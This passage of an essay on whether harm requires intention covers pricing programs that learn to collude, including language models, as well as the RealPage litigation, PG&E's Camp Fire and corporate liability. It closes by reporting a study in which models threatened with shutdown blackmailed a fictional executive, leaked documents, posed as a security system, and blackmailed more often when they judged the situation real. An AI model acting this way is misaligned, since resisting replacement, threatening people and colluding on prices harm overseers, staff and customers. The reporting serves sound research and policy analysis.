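The average gain was 85 per cent in the main experiment and ranged from 70 to 90 per cent depending on the learning rate and the amount of random choice. It fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

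Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, or years of real trading if each round lasted a few minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but much of what a program learns is specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

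### The forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained programs to undercut the other for a single round, then let both continue as they had learned to.

When both programs were charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The firm that cut first lost more in this price war than it had gained by undercutting its rival. Its total profit, with later rounds counting for less, fell by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

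Economists call this kind of response a punishment, and many use the word "collusion" only when the prospect of punishment keeps prices high. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude by that definition.

### Punishment or poor learning?

Prices may also have stayed high because the programs never learned that they could earn more by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues took this possibility seriously because an earlier experiment had produced high prices even with programs that had no memory, and so could not punish a rival for what it did in the last round.

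Two main results suggest that bad learning alone does not explain the high prices. First, the programs priced fairly competitively when punishment could not work. The profit gain dropped to 16 per cent when the discount factor fell to 0.35, so that future profit counted for little, and programs without memory also made only modest gains. Bad learning alone should have kept prices high in these tests too. Second, the trained programs played close to optimally. In about half the sessions, each program's play was a best response to the other's, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2 per cent of their profit by not playing a best response.

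In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran harder tests of the punishment explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of pricing programs in the same market and confirmed the high prices and the response to a forced price cut. They then switched off learning and forced one program to raise its price. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price, much as it had after an undercut. A cartel would have no obvious reason to punish a member for charging more.

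They also traced what happened from each of the 225 possible situations. In 89 per cent of pairs, all 225 led back to the same price or repeating cycle of prices. Prices therefore recover after a forced cut because they recover after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in their own programs, whose prices usually dropped before climbing back, but took it as a sign that the programs also punished joint departures from the high price.

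Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next calculated the best plan against each trained partner. A single undercut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, as before. But a program that followed the best plan, which could involve undercutting repeatedly, would have earned 17.5 per cent more on average. They argue that prices stay high because the programs never try such plans, not because the plans would fail.

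The new tests have limits. They used a fixed training period of two million rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead trained five pairs with a stopping rule like the original one, the best plan's gain was smaller, at 10.4 per cent. The tests also covered only this simple kind of Q-learning. The original finding that prices fall when programs ignore the future still counts against the view that the high prices are just a mistake. But the new tests give good reason to doubt that each program learned a general strategy of punishing rivals.

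Modeling mistakes alone can raise prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, a 2026 paper, studies programs that estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the price that looks best. The market described above shows how this fault could matter. If both firms raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.60, each loses fewer than 2 of its 47 customers, but a firm that does so alone loses about 12. A program that ignores its rival's price, and happens to raise its own when the rival does, will estimate that higher prices drive away few customers.

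Customers pay the same whether prices are high because of punishment or because of poor learning, but the cause affects how easily someone could bring prices down. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained programs with programs they had not trained with, and kept learning switched off, prices fell from 67 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13 per cent. Giving the programs 200 possible prices instead of 15 also brought prices much closer to the competitive level, though not all the way. Calvano and colleagues had found a smaller effect from adding possible prices, perhaps because they let the programs train until their behaviour settled.

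### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect seen in simulations also occurs where real customers could lose money. They studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices, such as how often it changed them. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt software may also differ from the rest in ways that affect profits. For example, a station might buy it because a new housing estate has brought more drivers. To address this problem, they used decisions made at a brand's headquarters, which depend much less on conditions near any one station.

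Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. Assad reports an increase of 9 per cent in an earlier working paper. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. For a station that had earned 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent increase would add about 1.10 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

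If the software had only helped stations forecast demand or save on staff, a station with no competitor should have benefited too, and so should a station that adopted it alone. The pattern suggests the software weakened competition. How it did so is unclear, because Assad and colleagues observed prices and not the programs' code. Programs that punish undercutting could produce this pattern, and so could programs that misjudge demand in the same way.

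### Language models that set prices

Many economists doubted that firms would ever use Q-learning programs because they need so much practice, but a language model can start setting prices immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, set prices for both firms in a market almost identical to Calvano and colleagues'. Each firm had its own copy, and the copies could influence each other only through their prices.

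In each of 300 rounds, a copy received the cost of the product, up to 100 rounds of past prices and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. Fish and colleagues added either a warning against actions that would reduce profitability or a statement that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but they were higher with the warning, which brought total profit close to the monopoly level.

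The models' notes suggest a reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the model's other notes in both cases, so the opposite effects must come from what the sentences said.

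In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first wording. Average profit was 27.19, so the profit gain was

(27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43.

That is lower than GPT-4 achieved with the same instructions, but still well above the competitive level. More capable models have come out since.

In other experiments, language models have found different ways to avoid competing. In a 2024 experiment described in *Institutional AI* (2026), firms run by language models divided up several products without communicating directly, each concentrating on some and leaving the rest to its rival. When Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, let models email one another, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

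### Did anyone intend the high prices?

Firms use pricing programs to make money. Their owners genuinely intend this, so a defender of the bridging premise can say that the harm comes from that intention. This makes the case less clear-cut than the bacteria example.

But wanting a profit does not explain why prices end up high. Smith's merchants wanted profits too, and competition made them sell cheaply. The German station owners presumably wanted to make money before 2017, and those who adopted the software wanted it equally whether or not their neighbours adopted it too. Yet margins rose only where both stations used the software. There, the two stations' prices had begun to respond to each other differently, which neither owner need have planned or even known about.

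Some owners will find out that the software is keeping prices high. One who then carries on using it is like the man who goes on pumping poisoned water for his wages. Fish and colleagues describe a more innocent case, in which a merchant asks a chatbot whether it would lead him to collude with other sellers. When they asked ChatGPT this, it answered that it would not. If several merchants received the same assurance and used the model to set their prices, customers could be overcharged even though every merchant had acted in good faith.

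Finding an intention to collude inside the programs is no easier. A Q-learning program's functional goal is to increase its own profit, which it registers after every round. Its table contains only estimates of profit, with nothing about customers or agreements. The language models are harder to classify because they wrote plans about avoiding price wars, and these plans affected what they charged. Dennett could describe such a model as intending to avoid a price war, while Searle would call this as-if intentionality. Even on Dennett's view, intending to avoid a price war is not the same as agreeing with a rival to do so.

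### Why the law looks for an agreement

Intention does matter when a court decides whether high prices are illegal. The main US law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms do not break it just by charging the same high price. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a plaintiff must have evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Such a commitment is close to a genuine intention shared by two or more firms.

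Two station owners who agree by phone to charge 1.78 have broken the law. If two pricing programs settle on 1.78 by trial and error, drivers pay the same price, but the owners have not agreed to anything and the programs have no minds with which to agree. Calvano and colleagues warned in 2020 that this kind of collusion would escape antitrust policy, which typically targets only explicit agreements. Other parts of the law, such as negligence, can make people liable for harm they did not intend, but section 1 requires an agreement.

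The rule makes sense because an owner can easily avoid phoning a competitor but cannot be expected to ignore the price on the sign across the road. If matching a competitor's price were illegal in itself, firms would hardly know how to comply. Officials have also tolerated high prices without an agreement partly because they thought people would rarely manage to sustain them. That assumption is less safe if programs can sustain high prices more easily.

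Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could demand a firm's pricing program and run it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with a human manager. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results show that testing only with a forced price cut would make many programs look as if they punished undercutting, even if they responded to a price rise in the same way. They recommend also testing each program with partners it has not interacted with before.

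US officials have begun to tell companies that they must understand the software they use. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But a company that investigates its software may find no agreement, and then the Sherman Act gives it little reason to lower its prices.

### RealPage and the new state laws

The largest US dispute over pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents to landlords. According to a 2024 Justice Department complaint, the software used private rent and lease information from competing landlords. Renters began filing a series of class actions in late 2022 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software had enabled landlords to collude (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case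 wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth almost $360 million in October 2026. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, states that the settling defendants deny all wrongdoing and have agreed to change their business practices, and that the court has not decided who is right. The settlements therefore do not establish that the landlords colluded or that using such software is illegal.

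A separate federal case in North Carolina has continued against some defendants. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in 2025, and the landlord Willow Bridge settled later, as Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports. RealPage argued that its settlement also ended several states' claims. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject this argument.

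Pricing software may also benefit tenants. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that it can make rents respond faster to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. He also mentions theoretical models in which better forecasts give firms more reason to undercut a cartel's price when they expect high demand. A ban on all such software could therefore deprive tenants of these benefits.

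The RealPage case fits the Sherman Act more easily than Calvano and colleagues' experiment does. The landlords chose to use the same company's software, and the renters could argue that this choice, together with the sharing of private data, amounted to an agreement. A plaintiff would have much less evidence of an agreement between two programs that learn separately.

New York and California changed their laws in October 2025 to make cases about shared pricing software easier to bring. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers residential rents. It treats landlords as having agreed not to compete if they knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that coordinates prices among them. A plaintiff does not have to show that the landlords ever spoke to one another. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers prices in general. It bans using a shared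 pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing another business into following the algorithm's recommendations. It also lets plaintiffs provide less detail at the start of a case to suggest that a conspiracy existed.

Both laws still depend on people acting together or knowingly. Two shops that train their programs separately, share no data and never discuss prices would probably fall outside both laws, even if their programs settled at 1.78.

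## Pacific Gas and Electric: corporate harm that nobody intended

A company can commit a serious crime without anyone in it intending harm. In June 2020 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a utility that supplies power to about 16 million Californians, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting the Camp Fire. Its chief executive entered the pleas in a Butte County courtroom, where the judge read out each victim's name. He had joined the company about six months after the fire, according to KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire*.

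### The hook on the tower

At about 6.15 a.m. on 8 November 2018, a C-shaped steel hook broke on a transmission tower near the community of Pulga. A live cable swung free, and the resulting electric arc started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Approving Proposed Settlement Agreement with Modifications* gives the toll as 85 deaths and 18,804 buildings. According to the Daily Herald, prosecutors charged Pacific Gas and Electric over 84 of the deaths because they could not prove that the utility had caused the other one.

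The line had carried power since 1921. The hook hung from a hole in a steel plate, and over the decades the two pieces of metal wore each other away. Staff of the commission that regulates PG&E saw that part of the broken surface was smooth, which they took as a sign of long wear. The rest was rough, where the last of the metal had snapped. PG&E's manual required workers to repair a part immediately, or make it safe, once it had lost more than half its material.

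The manual called for an annual air patrol and a detailed ground inspection every five years. Crews climbed towers like this one only if a specific problem required it. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported the regulator's findings that nobody had climbed this tower since at least 2001 and that replacing the hook in time could have prevented the fire. In the autumn of 2018, crews climbed about 80 towers on the line as part of a wider check of old equipment. They stopped on 5 November without reaching this one.

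The engineering firm Exponent later compared the line with similar ones. Before the fire, PG&E had inspected it about as often as the others and found about as many urgent faults per tower. When crews looked more closely after the fire, they found more urgent faults on this line than on any of the others, so PG&E's earlier inspections had not revealed a difference between the lines.

### Who knew about the wear

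Butte County prosecutors spent a year presenting evidence to a grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges. ABC10, a Sacramento television station, obtained the 5,300 pages of transcripts. Several inspectors testified that they had not known to look for worn hooks, and one had never heard of a hook failing.

Other employees did know about the wear. KQED reports that PG&E's materials laboratory had studied worn hooks and plates as early as 1987, and that the company later told a federal court it could not say what it had done with the results. In June 2018 the laboratory finished a study of worn plates from another line. It believed the plates were 72 years old and estimated that they would last another 25 to 28 years, or 97 to 100 in all, according to ABC10's *PG&E knew old power line parts had ‘severe wear’*. The estimate left out the possibility that a part might crack first. The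 hook that started the fire was probably 97 years old when it cracked.

The study recommended further inspections. Six days later, PG&E ordered crews to climb the towers on the line where the fire would start. The company did not answer when ABC10 asked whether the study and the order were connected. The supervisor who had requested the study testified that, as far as he knew, the company's leaders took no action on it. The senior director who planned replacements testified that he had told the chief executive at the time about the wildfire risk from dilapidated equipment. He had not known that hundred-year-old parts were still hanging from the towers.

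Money influenced how hard anyone looked. The line once had three scheduled inspections a year, but PG&E began cutting them in the 1990s. One flight plan gave a crew six hours to look at almost 1,700 towers, which leaves

6 × 3,600 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 12.7 seconds

for each. Every month, supervisors received a report that marked the cost of their inspections in green if it was low and red if it was high, and the results affected their bonuses. PG&E admitted this to a federal judge and has ended the practice.

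KQED also reports that in 2007 an engineer asked for $800,000 to replace a section of the line, warning that failure was imminent. The company set aside $200,000 but cancelled the work in 2009, over the project manager's objections.

According to the prosecutors, the cost of an inspection was a functional goal. The monthly reports tracked progress towards it, and the bonuses gave supervisors a reason to correct any overspending. None of the reports measured how much metal was left in the hooks. Similarly, the invented factory controller neglected the river because its objective covered only production.

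The district attorney concluded that a culture of putting profit above safety had led "otherwise good people" down a destructive path. Prosecutors considered charging individuals but decided they lacked the evidence. The lead prosecutor also told ABC10 that they had run out of time, because California limits such an investigation to one year. An executive may therefore have consciously accepted a risk to life, even though nobody could prove it. A man whose father died in the fire calls it "murder by omission".

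Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at PG&E wanted a fire. When PG&E and the regulator's safety staff settled the regulatory case, they stated that the case involved no allegation of deliberate misconduct. PG&E disputed most of the 12 violations the staff alleged in connection with the Camp Fire, and it denies having a policy of running equipment until it failed.

### What involuntary manslaughter requires

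Lawyers call the mental part of a crime *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Many American criminal codes distinguish four degrees of it, and some offences require none. An imaginary hook can illustrate them all:

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acting in order to cause the harm | A saboteur saws through the hook to start a fire |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the harm | A thief cuts the hook down for scrap, sure that the cable will start a fire |
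| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a serious risk | A manager reads that the hook may break and puts off the repair to save money |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice | A manager never asks whether hundred-year-old hooks wear out |
| Strict liability | No particular state of mind | The company pays for the fire even though it inspected every hook with care |

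California Penal Code's *Section 192* (2024) defines manslaughter as an unlawful killing "without malice", and one form of involuntary manslaughter is causing a death by doing something lawful but dangerous without due caution. Running a power line is lawful and can be dangerous, so doing it without due caution can be involuntary manslaughter if it starts a fire that kills someone, even if nobody intended the fire.

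The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 582. Involuntary Manslaughter* (2025) gives the instructions that a jury receives when the charge rests on a failure to perform a legal duty. Prosecutors must prove four things:

1. The defendant had a legal duty, for example to maintain property.
2. The defendant failed to perform it.
3. The failure was criminally negligent.
4. The failure caused the death.

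Criminal negligence is more than ordinary carelessness. The conduct must create a high risk of death or serious injury that a reasonable person could have recognised, whether or not the defendant did. According to a 2010 California ruling quoted by the legal research service Alexi, a sincere belief that there was no risk is no defence if the belief was unreasonable.

PG&E pleaded guilty, so no trial jury had to apply this test. But the charge shows that the law does not accept the strong form of the bridging premise, that harm requires an intention to harm. Legislators created the offence because people can kill others through neglect.

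### How a board can decide what its members reject

PG&E's employees each knew some of the facts. A group can also differ from its members in a stranger way, by reaching a judgement that most of them reject. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit analysed this possibility in a 2002 paper and in their book *Group Agency* (2011).

Suppose three directors of an imaginary utility vote on whether a part is worn, whether they should replace it if it is worn, and whether to replace it. They see no reason to replace it other than wear.

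| Director | The part is worn | If it is worn, replace it | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. B thinks the part can stay in use although it is worn, and C thinks it isn't worn. But a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the board adopts all three results as policy, its policy contradicts itself.

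List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. For connected propositions like these, no rule always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, gives every member equal weight and treats every proposition the same way.

A board can avoid contradiction by treating the propositions differently, for instance by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows from them. The board in the example would then replace the part, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

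The same procedure can commit a board to something every director opposes. Suppose the directors agree to put off a repair if and only if money is short, the line will hold for another year and no other saving is possible.

| Director | Money is short | The line will hold | No other saving is possible | Put off the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
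| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a board that votes on the conditions postpones the repair. If the line then fails, the decision will have harmed people even though no director thought it was right. Nothing in the evidence about the Camp Fire suggests that PG&E made its decisions this way, and real boards usually notice when nobody likes the result. The example shows that a board can make such a decision even when no director is careless or greedy.

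### Whether a company has intentions of its own

The American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies are agents and can bear moral responsibility. His argument relies on what he called a company's internal decision structure, meaning its chain of command and its rules for what counts as a company decision. French held that when executives follow those rules, their separate acts and motives combine into an act of the company, done for the company's reasons. For example, one executive may vote for a merger to please a friend and another to win promotion, while the company merges to enter a new market.

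List and Pettit reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They define an agent as anything that has states representing the world and states that motivate it, and that acts on both. A well-organised group can meet this condition. The voting examples support their case by showing that we cannot always work out a group's judgement on a question by counting its members' views on it. List does not believe that groups are conscious, so in his view a company can have intentions without feeling anything.

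Individualists think that only the people in a company are agents. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that an act is intentional only if whoever forms the intention also carries it out by moving their own body. A company has no body to move, so the acts belong to its employees. Searle accepts that people can intend things together, as orchestra players do, but he thinks every such intention is in some individual's head.

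An individualist can accept the arithmetic in the voting examples and still deny that the board has a mind of its own, because the directors' votes and the board's procedure together explain why it puts off the repair. List and Pettit can answer that a person has a mind even though the person's brain cells together explain what the person decides.

PG&E is a difficult case for both sides of the dispute over whether companies are agents. It signed contracts and made five-year plans, which looks like agency, but its planners did not know what its laboratory staff knew. If it was an agent in List and Pettit's sense, it was a badly integrated one. The bridging premise does not depend on settling this dispute. A company that counts as an agent can do harm without a conscious mind of its own. If PG&E was not an agent, then thousands of people caused a fire that none of them is known to have intended.

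### Adding up what employees know

American courts have had to decide what a company knows when no single employee knows enough. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars. Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* explains that on 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than this by cashing two to four cheques at once, each for less than 10,000 dollars. The bank filed no reports at the time.

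The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that the appeals court upheld this instruction. The court reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so. Lawyers now call this principle the collective knowledge doctrine.

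Prosecutors had used the doctrine against PG&E before the Camp Fire, after one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. NYU's *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* describes how they relied on collective knowledge to prove that the company had knowingly and wilfully broken the law. In August 2016, a jury convicted PG&E of several violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The company was on probation for those crimes when the hook broke.

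The doctrine has critics. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to let the government combine different employees' innocent knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times (2016) objected more broadly to the San Bruno prosecution, arguing that charging companies rather than the people who make their decisions lets wrongdoers escape responsibility.

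Employees' knowledge is also easier to combine than their intentions. If one employee knows how old a hook is and another knows how fast such hooks wear, a company that puts the two facts together can work out when the hook will fail. But one employee's intention to save money and another's intention to write an accurate report do not add up to an intention to burn down a town. In the bank's case, the jury also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully, which it could infer from flagrant indifference across the organisation. The doctrine therefore helps establish what a company should have acted on, but it does not show that the company wished to do harm.

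### Companies as a comparison for AI

In December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called companies "slow AI" in a talk at a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He argued that companies are artificial agents that pursue their own goals, above all profit, and that people have lived with them for centuries. Anyone who wants to know how AI might go wrong can therefore study the history of companies.

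Ted Chiang opened an essay for BuzzFeed News with Elon Musk's story about an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that companies already behave like this. In his view, the AI and companies both lack insight, the ability to notice and question one's own pattern of thinking. A person given the same task would at some point stop and ask whether it still made sense.

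Chiang thought that technology executives imagine a ruthless superintelligence because ruthless companies are what they know, and that they worry about the machine instead of their own businesses. He did not intend his comparison of companies to AI as support for warnings about AI, and the resemblance does not show that anyone will build a dangerous AI.

List made the comparison more systematically in a 2021 paper on group agency and AI. He treats companies and some AI systems as nonhuman, goal-directed agents, and argues that they raise similar questions about responsibility. He proposes that regulators allow an autonomous system in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built it to respond to moral considerations or someone has formally taken on liability for what it does.

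### The people inside the company

A defender of the bridging premise can object that a company is the wrong kind of example, because PG&E acted only through people who had genuine intentions. People meant to shorten the patrols and cancel the repair, and supervisors meant to earn their bonuses. If a company's harmful behaviour always consists of intentional acts by people, no company can show that intentions are unnecessary for harm.

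This objection succeeds against one use of the PG&E case, as evidence against the weaker reading of the bridging premise. That reading requires only that some genuine intention lie behind the harm, and the Camp Fire is consistent with it. Resistant bacteria are evidence against that reading.

The case still counts against concluding, as people do from the weaker reading, that there is little to fear if nobody means any harm. An investigator who knew the intentions of everyone at PG&E in 2018 would have found people who wanted to meet budgets, finish shifts and write accurate reports. The investigator could not have predicted the fire without also knowing what the monthly reports measured, who received the laboratory's findings and how much metal was left in the hook.

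To see what the intentions contributed, suppose that a supervisor shortens the patrols because he wants his bonus. If the company replaced him with a scheduling program that adjusted the time spent at each tower until the cost fell to a target, the patrols would still get shorter and the hook would wear at the same rate, even though the program doesn't want anything. The company could also use a program to replace the person who compiles the cost figures, and perhaps the one who divides up the repair budget.

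At each step, a functional goal replaces a person's intention in directing the work. The owners would still intend to make money, so the thought experiment never removes every intention from the company. It also applies only to jobs that software can do well enough, and how many there are is an engineering question. Within those limits, it shows that a harmful outcome can still occur without the particular intentions that once led to it.

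People inside a company can also prevent harm, because they can object to its decisions, which a cost target cannot do. At PG&E, an engineer warned that the line was about to fail, and a project manager objected when the company cancelled the work, though neither succeeded. The economist and legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan makes a related point about the law in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She writes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act with no identifiable person in that position.

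The objection is therefore right that companies and AI systems differ. But the people in a company are one of the main ways to control it, so other things being equal, we would have less reason to be confident that we could control a system that works without them.

### Ayres and Balkin: liability without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept the dismissal's first premise, that AI agents, at least present ones, do not have intentions in the way that humans do. But they argue that because much of the law on speech, copyright and crime makes liability depend on intention, a company might escape responsibility by using a program where it would once have used a person.

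Ayres and Balkin's solution is to judge conduct by objective standards, which courts already apply in many areas. Courts sometimes treat people as intending the foreseeable results of their actions, whatever was in their minds. In other cases, they ignore intention and consider whether people took enough care. Ayres and Balkin would hold responsible the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI programs, rather than the programs themselves. They argue that these people and companies should not owe a lower duty of care because they have replaced a human agent with an artificial one.

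Under US defamation law, a public official who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a senator, there may be no speaker with that state of mind. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of such statements, for example by acting on complaints about them.

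A formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 shows how a court can assess care without asking about intentions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss that could occur and *P* is the amount by which the precaution lowers its probability. Suppose that a test of an AI agent costs 200,000 dollars and lowers the chance of a 50-million-dollar loss by one percentage point. Then *P* × *L* is 500,000 dollars, and a company that skips the test is negligent.

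Under strict liability, the company would pay for the loss even if it had run the test. Victims would not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which can be very hard when even the developers do not fully understand the system. The company would also have a reason to use the agent less where the remaining risk is high. But strict liability may discourage useful systems along with dangerous ones, since developers seldom receive the full benefit of what they build but would bear the full cost of its accidents.

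Legislators have since moved some way in this direction. California passed a law in 2025 that prevents defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, an injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was at fault.

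*Law-Following AI*, by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), takes the idea further. It covers agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and so could also commit crimes that people commit by computer. It proposes that developers design such agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. This would prevent some harm, whereas liability mostly takes effect after someone has been hurt.

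Some wrongs, such as fraud, require intent, so a finding of negligence does not establish them. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) lists factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay think the system need not be a legal person for this. A court could then find that a program's conduct amounted to deliberate deception and hold its developer or user responsible, without deciding whether the program has a mind.

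All these proposals depend on somebody being able to pay. When PG&E announced its plea, it put the fine and costs of its criminal case at about $4 million. Its regulator imposed a separate penalty of $1.937 billion for the fires of 2017 and 2018, CBS News reports, and the company agreed to settlements of $25.5 billion while it was bankrupt. Victims received part of their compensation through a trust that held PG&E shares, so the amount they got depended on how well the company whose line had started the fire did afterwards. A small firm that runs a powerful AI agent might have far less money to compensate its victims. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the limit of the policy.

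## Language models that blackmailed in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of models doing an employee's job. Researchers placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers in fictional companies, gave them ordinary business goals and let them send email. Many of the models blackmailed an executive. "Blackmail" here means that a model sent a threat to reveal a secret unless the recipient gave in to a demand, whether or not the model meant anything by it.

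### The scenario and the results

The main scenario worked roughly as follows:

1. The researchers put the model in charge of a company's email and give it a goal, such as advancing American industrial competitiveness.
2. The model reads emails which reveal that the company is changing direction in a way that conflicts with this goal.
3. Other emails reveal that the company will shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it, and that Kyle Johnson, an executive who could stop this, is having an affair.
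4. The model writes out some reasoning and then acts, for example by sending a message.

The technology news site VentureBeat quotes a message in which Claude told Johnson that his wife and the board would receive "detailed documentation of your extramarital activities" unless he cancelled the shutdown. Johnson does not exist, so nobody received the threat. The rates for five of the models were:

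| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Each rate comes from 100 runs, so chance alone could move a figure of 80 per cent by about 8 points either way.

The researchers then changed parts of the story to find out which mattered. When they removed both the conflict over goals and the plan to replace the model, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. Either factor alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour. In a related scenario, all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs when the company's new direction conflicted with their goals, even though nobody threatened to replace them.

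When the researchers told the models not to jeopardise human safety or use people's personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent.

They also asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that Claude's conclusion caused the difference, because something else in a run could have led to both the conclusion and the blackmail.

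### A threat as a means to an end

Harm was a means to an end in this scenario. Grok 3 Beta wrote that using the affair was "risky and unethical" but might be the most effective way to force a delay. Its reasoning gave no sign that it valued Johnson's distress for its own sake. Like the nephew who kills his uncle for an inheritance, the model would not have needed the harm if it could have gotten the result another way.

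In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Johnson's wife instead of threatening him. It posed as an automated security system and falsely claimed that company policy required it to report misconduct. Bennett would allow talk of wants only where they explain different kinds of behaviour together, and a threat to one person and a false report to another are at least a small example of that.

The functional goal here is the business goal that the researchers supplied, perhaps together with staying in operation. The model learns about its situation from the emails. It also looks ahead, at least in what it writes, by predicting what Johnson will do if he receives the threat. Nobody instructed the models to blackmail anyone, but the researchers did build a situation in which blackmail was likely, so a defender of the bridging premise can trace the result back to the researchers' intentions. A real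 company that set up its email agent carelessly would have no such intention.

The models' written reasoning is limited evidence of why they blackmailed, because it may not reflect the process that produced the action. In one experiment, models that had used a hint to answer a question mentioned the hint only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. The changes to the scenario are better evidence because they don't rely on the models' explanations. Blackmail almost disappeared when the scenario included neither the conflict nor the threat of replacement.

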